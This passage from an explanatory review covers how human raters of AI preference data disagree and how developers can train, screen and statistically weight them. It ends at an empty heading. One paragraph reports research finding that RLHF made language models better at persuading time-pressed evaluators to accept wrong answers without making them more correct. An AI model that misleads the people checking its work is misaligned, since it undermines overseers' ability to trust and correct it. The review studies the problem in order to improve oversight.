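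The planned pilot would compare three versions of Tülu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts to check whether the measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish between models. It could not show that strained raters caused any difference, particularly since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's training.

Researchers could run a simpler test for fatigue or strain by showing raters the same pairs early and late in a shift, in random order. Random error should move votes in both directions, while a shared change in the raters' state should move them mostly in one. Researchers could also include answers with known flaws to test whether tired raters notice fewer flaws or become more or less willing to report the ones they notice.

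### Deciding what to do about the cause

A developer who knows why raters disagree must still decide whose vote should count. Coyne argues that this depends on which of three roles the developer wants raters to play. Raters can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can hold authority, like members of a small legislature, because they represent the people the system affects.

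Coyne doesn't discuss missed features separately, but the roles have different implications for the database example:

| Role of raters | Some raters miss the flaw | Raters weigh the flaw differently |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | Correct the label, and train or replace the rater | Apply the developer's standard |
| Give evidence about facts | Rely on raters who can detect the flaw | Ask only whether the flaw is there |
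| Give evidence about preferences | Keep the vote if users would miss the flaw too | Record the share on each side |
| Hold authority | Explain the flaw and let them vote again | Count everyone's vote under a fair rule |

When raters extend the developer's judgement, the developer can overrule them freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If an engineer and a novice disagree about how much security matters in a student's exercise, the developer decides and adds the answer to the instructions.

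When raters give evidence about facts, their votes count only as far as they can detect the truth. Taking a majority works only if raters are independent and right more often than not, so one engineer's vote may be better evidence than those of four novices who all miss the injection flaw. (Statistical methods for weighting raters appear in "Learning from raters of unequal skill".)

If the developer wants to know what users prefer, correcting the novices' votes could make the data less accurate, because novices who overlook the flaw may correctly predict that most students will like the insecure function. To learn what students would choose if they understood the risk, the developer should explain it to all the raters and ask again. The developer should also specify which of these two preferences the dataset records.

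Developers have the least freedom to intervene when raters hold authority. They can tell a representative panel about the flaw, as an expert witness informs a jury, but a member who understands it and still prefers the commented version keeps an equal vote. Coyne warns that a company could claim to defer to its raters while keeping control, which would make it look less responsible for the results than it is.

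Coyne recommends splitting the overall preference into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For example, engineers could report whether the function is safe, and students could choose the clearer explanation. Someone still has to decide how much clarity can make up for a security risk. Coyne acknowledges that this question remains open and suggests that developers choose among the same three roles to answer it.

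Whether a developer should exclude inconsistent raters also depends on the role the developer gives them. Excluding people who answer at random improves the data when raters are giving evidence about facts, but when raters have the authority to set the policy, excluding the inconsistent ones changes who decides. In the harm ratings, a panel without the less consistent raters would have set a stricter policy.

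## Training raters and designing the rating task

Developers can reduce disagreement before it enters a dataset by choosing raters more carefully, training them, checking their work or changing the task. Each method works on some causes of disagreement and leaves others untouched:

| Method | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Missed features and random error, by excluding people prone to them | Blind spots shared by whoever wrote the test |
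| Worked examples | Unclear instructions, different standards, features that one example makes recognisable | Lapses of attention |
| Practice with immediate feedback | Missed and misread features, different standards | Errors in the answer key |
| Discussion | Unclear instructions, different standards | Mistakes the whole group makes |
| Hidden test items | Carelessness | Flaws that no test item contains |
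| Monitoring for drift | Changes in a rater's criterion or standard during the work | Errors present from the start |

Most of the evidence comes from performance appraisal, where people score employees' work, and from the scoring of school and language tests. Both fields use "correct" scores that experts have agreed on, which preference data usually lacks.

### Choosing raters and checking their work

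*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) follows 1,329 people who scored short written answers in American school English tests. All had a four-year degree. They studied a rubric and example answers for each score, then practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the experts' scores on at least seven of the ten answers in one of two sets and come within one point on the rest of that set.

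Many weak raters will pass a test this short. If we ignore the rule about larger errors, a rater who matches the experts 60 percent of the time has a 62 percent chance of passing at least one set. With a single set of 50 answers and the same pass mark, that rater would pass only about 10 percent of the time, while 97 percent of raters whose true accuracy is 80 percent would still pass.

Even so, raters' qualifying results predicted their accuracy on the job, while their experience and education did not. For work of this kind, a sample of someone's judgements seems to be a better guide to accuracy than a CV. That may not be true of tasks that involve finding hidden flaws, because scoring a child's paragraph against a rubric doesn't require specialist knowledge.

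During the work, about one answer in 20, or roughly 485 per rater, was a hidden test that experts had already scored. Because raters couldn't tell which answers were tests, they couldn't save their effort for them. The raters' accuracy as a group didn't rise or fall over time, but each rater's accuracy varied from day to day, and the evening shift was slightly less accurate than the day shift.

A developer therefore has to monitor each rater, which takes many test items. If a rater is normally right 85 percent of the time, their score on 20 items has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a ten-point drop could easily be due to chance.

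Differences between answers explained much more of the variation in accuracy than differences between raters did. Some answers were hard for everyone. But all of these raters had passed the screening and training, so the result doesn't show that either was unnecessary.

Developers could use the same method for preference data by planting pairs in which one response is known to be better. One pair might contain the database function with the injection flaw and an otherwise identical function without it. A rater who often chose the flawed function would need training or should not be judging code.

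### Teaching a shared standard

Early workplace training warned raters about common errors such as leniency and halo, which means letting an overall impression influence every separate score. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and then had them rate people on videotape. Error training reduced halo but did not make the ratings more accurate. Someone warned about halo can spread their scores out more without knowing which ones to change. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and also reduced leniency.

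The goal of frame-of-reference training is to give raters the same idea of good and bad work. A trainer defines each quality and describes what strong and weak performance looks like. The raters then score an example and compare their scores, and the trainer explains what the score should have been.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined over four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and confirmed that this training improves accuracy. Two of the largest gains were in how closely a rater's scores rise and fall with the correct scores from one person to the next, and in accuracy about what the person being rated had done. The second gain suggests that the training affects what raters notice or remember, as well as the standard they apply.

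Four experiments tested rater training with 471 American undergraduates, who scored two videos of managers in a meeting, one strong and one weak. The difference between the two performances accounted for 54.6 percent of the variation in trained students' scores, compared with 33.5 percent in a control group. Differences in how individual students responded to the two performances accounted for 13.0 percent with training and 22.8 percent without it. Both groups scored the strong manager about the same, but untrained students gave the weak one higher scores. With only two videos, something else about those managers could have affected the result.

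Rater training doesn't always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they judged trainees' stitching and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for knots, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

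McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated the components of training. Practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. The lesson about standards made raters agree more, but it did not make them more accurate than a control group. A developer who measured only agreement would have concluded that the lesson improved the labels. The benefit of feedback fits the Czech experiment on AI text, where only the people who learned the right answer after each pair improved.

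Group discussion may be unnecessary when experts have already settled the correct scores. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self‐Paced and Collaborative Frame‐of‐Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* reports on 66 essay raters who were randomly assigned to train alone or in a group and then scored the same 50 essays. Solo training worked as well as the group sessions, which were slower and more expensive.

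Example responses alone may provide much of the benefit of rater training. In Davis (2014), raters of a speaking test met operational standards even before their training, possibly because they had heard example responses. In the later sessions, they reviewed the rubric and the examples before scoring, a low-effort precaution against drift.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Training can make raters agree more by teaching them all the same mistake. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 database functions is safe. Fifty are safe and 50 are unsafe. Of the unsafe functions, 30 paste the customer's name into a query unchanged. The other 20 delete quotation marks from the name first, but an attacker can get around that in these cases. Before training, each rater is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of function, and their errors are independent.

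A trainer then teaches them to recognise pasted-in names but wrongly adds that deleting quotation marks makes a function safe. Afterwards the raters judge 95 percent of the first 80 functions correctly and get all of the last 20 wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 80% | 76% |
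| Accuracy of a majority of three | 90% | 79% |

Kappa more than doubles while accuracy falls. The majority vote loses more accuracy than a single rater does, because the raters now share many of their errors. Hidden test items would not reveal the problem if the trainer had also written the answer key, since each rater would match the key 96 percent of the time. To discover the mistake, someone would have to attack the functions and see which ones failed, or ask an engineer who had not taken or designed the course.

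A preference for longer answers or a particular tone would be harder to expose, because no attack can prove the trainer wrong.

### What a rubric leaves to the rater

A rubric turns a general question into a list of things to check. If the list includes whether user input can enter the database command, a novice who would otherwise have read only the comments will at least look at the command. The novice still has to recognise the flaw, and may look less carefully for problems that the rubric doesn't list.

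The people who write a rubric can't foresee every case, as the psychiatrists' scale for boundaries showed, so it can help to have raters revise it. According to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, Harsch and Martin had novice raters revise the wording of a writing scale during their weekly training, and agreement rose when raters used the new version. The clearer wording may have helped, or the raters may have understood the scale better after arguing over it.

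A rubric with clear criteria may still not determine which answer wins. Suppose it asks whether an answer explains the code, has comments, is secure and is short. Answer A meets only the first two criteria, and answer B meets only the last two. If the first two have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If we swap the weights, B wins by the same margin. Without weights, either answer could win, so each rater has to decide how to combine the criteria, and the label doesn't show how they did so.

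*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap using MultiPref, whose raters compare answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also say which is better overall. The researchers counted an answer as the winner only if it was better on at least one of the three criteria and worse on none. Otherwise, neither answer won.

When they applied the rule to a rater's own judgements on the criteria, it contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6 percent). When they kept the overall choice but replaced the rater's criterion judgements with the average of the other three raters' judgements, the rule contradicted the choice in 780 of the same comparisons (28.8 percent). Substituting a single other rater's judgements produced a similar gap, so averaging wasn't the cause.

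Neither set of judgements required a trade-off in any of these comparisons, so different weights for the three criteria can't explain the contradictions. The raters disagreed about which answer was more helpful, truthful or harmless. Some may have missed an error that others noticed. But "helpful" is so broad that two raters who noticed everything could still disagree, because one values a patient explanation and the other values safe code.

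The 0.6 percent figure also may not mean that raters used the criteria to reach their overall choice. They could have picked a favourite first and marked the criteria to match, which is the halo effect again. A moment of inattention would also affect both a rater's criterion judgements and their overall choice, but not the other three raters' judgements.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether raters make trade-offs consistently. For each rater, they took up to four earlier choices in which the rater's criteria had conflicted and looked for weights on those criteria that would explain the choices. They found such weights for 78 of 80 raters, but this is weak evidence of consistency because each rater had only about two such choices. The weights predicted a winner in 110 later comparisons that the strict rule had left undecided. Raters had named a winner in 106 of these, and the prediction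 differed from the rater's choice in 15 percent of those cases.

In HUMAINE, a dataset where people compare chatbots on four criteria, raters' overall choice went against the majority of their own criteria in only 28 of the 723 cases where three criteria favoured one chatbot and the fourth favoured the other. Following the majority would be a poor way to judge the database functions if A were clearer, friendlier and better commented, and B's only advantage were safety. One rule that Pan and colleagues tested avoids this problem by producing no winner when safety is the only criterion against the majority.

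Language models that judge by rubrics also supply their own rule for trade-offs when the rubric lacks one, often without stating it. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol 400 comparisons with conflicting criteria and no rule for trade-offs. It named a winner in 176 and did not state the assumption behind its choice in 119 of those. When instructed that a conflict has no winner, it named none. A developer could give human raters a similar rule, or ask them to record which criterion decided their choice.

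### Scoring answers singly or choosing between two

Developers usually ask raters to compare answers because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than separate scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper that examines whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the format.

The researchers recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data. In one format, people scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and said how much better it was, or said they had no preference. The same people judged the same material in both formats, at different times and in a different order, and two people judged each item. The researchers left "quality" undefined so that people would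 bring their own interpretations.

Comparisons were no more reliable than separate scores. Weighted kappa was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for separate scores. When the researchers converted the scores into choices to make the formats easier to compare, kappa was 0.38 for the converted scores and 0.40 for direct choices.

Raters also disagreed about different items in the two formats. Disagreement over an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with disagreement over it in the other. The overlap between the most contested items in each format was 0.25, where 1 means the same items and chance would give roughly 0.11. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are inherently ambiguous and that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item.

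However, random error could produce the same pattern. If two people disagreed over an item because one of them lost concentration, we wouldn't expect them to disagree over it again, whatever the format. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so we can't separate the two explanations. People weren't very consistent across formats. The kappa between the choices implied by their scores and their own direct choices was 0.50, only moderately better than the 0.38 to 0.40 between different people using one format. Changing the format, random error or both must have altered many answers.

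Removing the items with the largest disagreements raised weighted kappa to at least 0.70 in both formats. The researchers took this as a sign of good data, but removing such items raises agreement whatever caused the disagreement, as it did for HelpSteer3-Preference.

The format still affects how the labels can be used. Lambert explains that developers can turn separate scores into preference data by pairing the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. This is safest when the same person scored both answers, because raters can differ in strictness, as the psychiatrists did.

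Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers to it. Someone who puts an opinion into a prompt may reward an answer for agreeing with it. Using a different judge could avoid this, but it makes long conversations impractical because each turn would have to wait for the other person.

### What raters believe about the model

Raters judging an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, often see only part of the task and have to guess how the rest will go. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to swerve will prefer the inland road, even if both noticed the same things and care equally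 about speed and safety.

The researchers tested whether changing such beliefs would change people's preferences. They randomly assigned people recruited online to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other showed driving that left more room for error.

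People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious roughly two-thirds of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

The final analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 original participants. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, which required extreme confidence about two obvious comparisons, and then counted only answers that the remaining people gave with extreme confidence. The videos could have changed how confident people felt, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. Some participants may also have taken the crash video as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted.

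To describe such preferences, Dandekar and colleagues adapt the usual formula for comparisons. Leaving out a discount on later steps, the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(α [ΣA(1) − ΣA(2)])

A is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in that situation, assuming the agent then behaves as the rater expects. The sum runs over the actions in a clip, and α is larger when the rater chooses more consistently. Two raters with the same goals can get different values of A if they expect the agent to behave differently.

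A rater's wrong belief about how often an agent moves at random can make the trained agent perform worse. In one simulation, an agent learned to cross a grid with dangerous cliff squares from the preferences of artificial raters. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average return of 7.92 with a rater that correctly assumed this and 3.47 with one that assumed random moves half the time. When the agent had a 50 percent chance of moving at random, it earned −7.36 with a rater that correctly assumed this and −8.45 with one that assumed no random moves. With a 10 percent chance, however, the agent did better with a rater that assumed no random moves.

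Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or periodically showing them clips of its latest behaviour as they work. Both take little effort, but the developer has to choose the clips carefully, because a single dramatic crash could make raters too cautious about an agent that rarely crashes.

### Pointing out possible flaws

Instead of training raters to find flaws, a developer can have a language model suggest possible flaws. Raters then only have to check the suggestions, which may take less skill. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reports that people who read model-written critiques of summaries found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them.

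McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, which is direct evidence that human raters miss features when they label. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

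The value of such help therefore depends on whether the rater can recognise a false warning. Suppose 20 of 100 functions are unsafe, and a model flags 16 of them along with 16 of the 80 safe ones. A novice who believes every warning catches 16 unsafe functions but wrongly rejects 16 safe ones. An engineer who dismisses three-quarters of the false warnings wrongly rejects only four. Even experts accept some bad suggestions, as the professionals did when they reviewed planted error marks in translations.

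If every rater sees the same warnings, they may all make the same mistakes, as in the training example. These shared mistakes would be easier to detect if raters saw critiques from different models or gave a first verdict before seeing any critique.

Newer models are far more capable, but their judgements can still differ from those of human raters. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 23 MultiPref pairs in which all four raters had found each answer better in some respect. The model saw each pair in both orders and gave 45 usable responses. In 16 of them, it found no such conflict and named a winner. Either the model or the raters may have missed something, but a rater who relied on the model would have seen the choice differently from the original four.

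For some judgements, paying human raters to reread may be a better use of money than buying critiques. Model ratings seemed to add little to Cooper's ratings of philosophical critiques, for example.

### What training costs, and what it can erase

Quality checks use labels that could have gone into the dataset. In the school tests, one in 20 scored answers was a hidden test item, and raters scored 15 percent of the real answers twice, so scoring 100 new answers took about 121 scores. If every label costs the same, similar checks would use roughly $87,000 of the half-million-dollar contract that Lambert describes.

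Time can be a tighter limit than money. Lambert says buyers must book math and coding raters weeks ahead, and hope to see the data improving their model by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract. A buyer who discovers in week four that the raters learned the wrong rule has little time to retrain them. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never contributes to a final model.

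Training can also remove differences that the developer should have kept. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer the commented version of some harmless code and 40 percent prefer the short one. Untrained raters who resemble those users would agree with one another 52 percent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give the commented version a lead of 0.41. If training persuades 95 percent of raters to choose the commented version, agreement rises to about 90 percent and the lead to 2.94. The language model will then favour comments much more strongly, and nothing in the dataset will show that 40 percent of users prefer the short version.

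If raters are meant to represent users rather than apply the developer's standard, it would be safer to train them only on questions with right answers, such as whether a function has an injection flaw, and to let them decide for themselves how much code comments matter.

Training raters to spot a particular flaw might also change their tastes, for example by making them suspicious of friendly explanations, much as training on AI-made faces made people suspicious of real ones. The developer can check for this by including some pairs in which neither answer has a flaw and randomly choosing which raters to train first. If trained and untrained raters vote differently on those pairs, the training has changed more than their ability to spot the flaw.

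## Learning from raters of unequal skill

The mix of raters can decide which of the two database functions a reward model scores higher, so it helps to know where the balance tips. Suppose that experts choose answer A, the readable but insecure one, 10 percent of the time and novices choose it 70 percent of the time. In a pool with one expert to nine novices, A wins this share of the labels:

0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.64

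The Bradley–Terry formula turns that share into a reward gap of ln(0.64 / 0.36) = +0.58 in A's favour. With equal numbers of experts and novices, A wins 40 percent of the labels and the gap is −0.41. The gap changes sign when experts make up a third of the pool.

Collecting more labels from the same pool makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 after 100 labels and from 0.53 to 0.62 after 10,000. A majority of five raters from this pool picks the flawed answer 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 99.8 percent of the time.

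Training can then make matters worse, because it reinforces whatever answers raters reward, whether or not they are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. RLHF did not make the models better at either task, but it increased the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems. Time pressure probably explains some of the missed errors, so this is evidence about fallible raters in general, not novices in particular.

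### Estimating skill without an answer key

A developer can use the right answers to grade its raters, or use the raters' skill to weight their votes and work out the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once when neither is known. Their example was a patient's medical record, which can contain errors that nobody can check against the truth.

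Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe a version for training classifiers. Leaving out the classifier, it works like this:

1. Use the share of votes for each option as a provisional answer to each item.
2. Grade every rater against the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to the raters with better grades.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

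If a rater is right with probability a, whichever answer is correct, their vote gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90 percent of the time, 0.41 for someone who is right 60 percent of the time, and 0 for someone who guesses. One expert at 90 percent can therefore outvote five novices at 60 percent, but not six.

The full model keeps a table for each rater, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each label for each true answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to preference data with three labels: A, B and tie. The table can distinguish a rater who chooses "tie" whenever the choice is hard from one who picks a side at random. This distinction would matter for a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference, where one vendor's raters clustered around ties.

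The method assumes that each rater is equally good at all items of the same kind and that raters make mistakes independently. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption quite holds for radiologists, who may be especially good at finding certain lesions and nearly all recognise an advanced cancer.

### From labels to comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model treats each item separately, so it makes no use of the fact that an answer that beats one rival will probably beat others too. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the idea of rater skill with the Bradley–Terry formula. In their model, Crowd-BT, the probability that rater k prefers A is

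P_k(A over B) = η_k σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_B − s_A)

where s is an answer's score and η_k is the probability that the rater reports the true preference. With η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. With η = 0.5 both answers always have an even chance, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. With η = 0 the rater reliably reports the opposite of the truth, and the model turns their votes around. If A leads by 2 points, a rater with η = 0.9 chooses it 80 percent of the time and a rater with η = 0.1 chooses it 20 percent of the time.

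Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons by 624 crowdworkers, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. It ordered 69.8 percent of text pairs correctly, compared with 68.2 percent for Bradley–Terry alone. The gain was small, perhaps because most of the workers were already reliable. In a simulation where raters reported the true preference two-thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 80.0 to 86.9 percent.

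Many recent methods put the rater's skill inside the formula instead. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use

P_k(A over B) = σ(β_k (s_A − s_B))

where β_k is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is systematically wrong.

The two formulas describe different kinds of weak rater. A rater who picks the better answer 73 percent of the time when it leads by 2 points has β = 0.5 in the first formula or η = 0.80 in Crowd-BT. For a lead of 6 points, the β formula predicts that the same rater will be right 95 percent of the time, while Crowd-BT predicts only 80 percent. The β formula suits a rater who is unsure about small differences but notices large ones, rather than a novice who can't recognise an injection flaw and will miss a catastrophic one as easily as a trivial one. Crowd-BT handles the novice a little better, but it spreads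 the novice's errors evenly over all comparisons, although they are concentrated on the pairs with hidden flaws.

### When most raters share a blind spot

Raykar and colleagues argue for their method with the case of a single true expert outvoted by novices who all make the same mistake. But their procedure starts from the majority vote, so in that case it can rate the expert as less reliable than the novices.

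Suppose the novice-heavy pool judges 1,000 pairs, and in 200 of them the answer that reads better hides a flaw. On the other 800 pairs, experts and novices both choose the better answer 80 percent of the time. On the 200 flawed pairs, experts are right 90 percent of the time and novices 30 percent. The consensus will tend to be right about the ordinary pairs and wrong about the flawed ones. If we simplify and assume that it always is, grading everyone against it gives these results:

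| Rater | Actually right | Agrees with consensus | Weight deserved | Weight received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 82% | 66% | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Novice | 70% | 78% | 0.85 | 1.27 |

The method gives the expert about half the weight of a novice, when the expert should get nearly twice as much as a novice. This makes the expert easier to outvote, although the method was meant to protect the expert's vote.

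If all the pairs had hidden flaws, the expert would agree with the consensus only 10 percent of the time. Crowd-BT would then treat the expert as reliably picking the worse function and count each of the expert's votes for the secure function as evidence for the insecure one. The same votes would fit equally well if the expert were right and the novices reliably picked the worse function, so the votes alone cannot show which explanation is true.

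*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) analyses this ambiguity for a method that learns a reward function while learning whether to trust, ignore or reverse each rater. All raters start with equal influence, so the larger group sets the direction of the learned reward, and the method then treats each rater according to whether they agree with that direction. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99 percent of the time. On questions that only an expert can answer, a pool with nine novices for every expert does not have a reliable majority.

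Items with known answers can break the tie, and Chen and colleagues found that a few may be enough. They simulated a pool whose members reported the true preference only a third of the time on average. When they started Crowd-BT from the assumption that every rater was perfect, it ordered 10.9 percent of pairs correctly, so its ranking was almost reversed. When they started it from each rater's results on five pairs with known answers, it ordered 89.7 percent correctly. Five pairs give only a rough measure of one rater's skill, but that was enough to keep the ranking from being reversed.

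The known items have to include the kind of flaw that some raters catch and others miss. On ordinary pairs, the experts and novices in the example above would both score 80 percent, so the test would not distinguish them. If half of the test pairs contained hidden flaws, experts would score 85 percent and novices 55 percent, which gives weights of 1.73 and 0.20.

Chen and colleagues also suggest creating known items without an expert by using pairs that more than ten people have judged with at least 90 percent agreement. This is reasonable if the bad raters are careless, but if they tend to make the same mistake, the known items could record that mistake as the correct answer.

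Some newer methods don't use known answers. Shejole and colleagues estimate scores and rater skill together, and report that their method works well even when some raters guess or answer backwards. They also prove that the calculation converges and that each step comes close to the best available solution. Those guarantees concern how well the model fits the votes, so the scores can still be wrong if most raters are mistaken.

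Rater skill may also be unusually hard to estimate from preference data. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns one expertise value per rater while training a language model. The method ranked the raters correctly in every test. Reliable raters had a true value of 0.9. On tasks with several options, the method's estimates for them fell between 0.81 and 0.99, but on a task with two options, its estimate for a reliable rater was only 0.28. One reason may be that two people guessing between A and B agree half the time, while people guessing among many options seldom agree.

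### Skill that varies with the subject

A security engineer may judge poorly whether an explanation suits a beginner, while a teacher may judge that very well but miss the injection flaw. One number per rater can't represent these differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind RLHF, lists the use of a fixed number across all contexts as a limitation of the β approach.

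In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) made β depend on the comparison as well as the rater. They worked with simulated robots instead of text. Four artificial teachers compared clips of a program's behaviour, and the program learned from their preferences to balance a pole on a cart or to make a two-legged figure walk. Each teacher judged reliably in one region of the possible behaviours and less reliably further from it. All four had the same goals, so every disagreement came from differences in skill or random error.

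The researchers compared choosing a teacher at random with always choosing the one who knew most about the clips in question. The table gives the average reward over five runs, with the standard deviation:

| Choice of teacher | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement in balancing could be, since the results varied so much from run to run.

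Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise, often because the two clips belonged to different regions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by asking about pairs of similar clips. This raised the walking score slightly, to 950, but lowered the balancing score to 580, perhaps because the program learned little from very similar clips. When they also favored pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, the scores were 794 for balancing and 939 for walking.

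The two database functions pose the same difficulty. One answer is clearer and the other is more secure, so a rater needs to understand both qualities to compare them well. Avoiding such pairs is unattractive for a chatbot developer, because the model needs to learn how clarity and security trade off.

The program in these experiments had access to each teacher's exact skill level on every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that no developer could know this about real people, and leave estimating it to others. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues have since learned a reward function together with rater expertise that varies with context. That work mostly assumes no rater is systematically wrong, and it still needs a set of comparisons the developer already trusts to decide which version of the model to keep.

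### Choosing whom to ask

Experts cost more and some questions don't need them, so the most skilled rater isn't always the best one to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of rater as part of the learning problem. At each step, the system either acts on what it has learned or pays to ask a particular rater for another comparison. It plans several steps ahead, weighing what it might learn from an answer against the cost of asking.

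In Freedman and colleagues' main experiment, a program recommended AI conferences to a student who found some kinds of paper more relevant than others. On each simulated day, it could either recommend a conference or ask one of three professors which of two kinds of paper was more relevant. One professor answered at random, one almost at random and one almost perfectly. The researchers ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each, for 1,000 simulated days. The program earned the most reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately when it could choose which professor to ask. When it could not choose, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

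It also beat programs that gathered opinions for a fixed period and then stopped learning, which is how most developers collect preference data. But those programs could get opinions only from the professor who answered almost at random, so the comparison exaggerates the harm of a fixed schedule.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a less reliable teacher can sometimes be more informative. A nearly perfect teacher always prefers the more relevant paper, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3, so their answers reveal the order but not the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 0.5 would choose the better paper 62 percent of the time for a 1-point gap and 82 percent for a 3-point gap, so over many answers the error rate shows how large the gap is. However, the almost random professor in the experiment had a β of 0.01, which makes the two rates differ by only half a percentage point, a difference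 that a thousand days would hardly be enough to detect.

The argument also works only for random error. A novice who can't see an injection flaw prefers the insecure code equally often whether the flaw exposes one customer or all of them, so those mistakes don't indicate how serious the flaw is.

The idea of choosing raters predates its use in RLHF. Chen and colleagues' 2013 system chose both the pair to compare and the person to ask. It sometimes asked about pairs whose order it had already estimated with high confidence, to test the rater. With too little testing, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the system kept giving work to bad raters. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) describes a method that sends the items most likely to be mislabeled to the most reliable people. In *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient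 Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) planned which pairs to compare and which workers to ask under a fixed budget.

A developer can apply the same principle by routing each comparison to a suitable rater, but a great deal depends on how it decides which pairs need an expert. Take the 1,000 pairs from the earlier example, and suppose a novice's label costs $1 and an expert's costs $10. One policy is to ask two novices and call in an expert when they disagree. Another is to run an automatic check for code that puts user input into a command, and to send those pairs straight to an expert. Suppose the check picks out 250 pairs, including 180 of the 200 with hidden flaws:

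| Policy | Cost | Right overall | Right on flawed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One novice per pair | $1,000 | 70% | 30% |
| One expert per pair | $10,000 | 82% | 90% |
| Expert if two novices disagree | $5,400 | 81% | 47% |
| Expert if the check flags the pair | $3,250 | 81% | 84% |

Both routing policies come close to the experts' overall accuracy. But calling in an expert only when novices disagree leaves most of the hidden flaws undetected, because both novices choose the wrong answer on 49 percent of flawed pairs and the expert never sees those pairs. Disagreement is useful for detecting careless ratings and close answers, but not very useful for detecting flaws that every rater missed.

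### Training on labels that may be wrong

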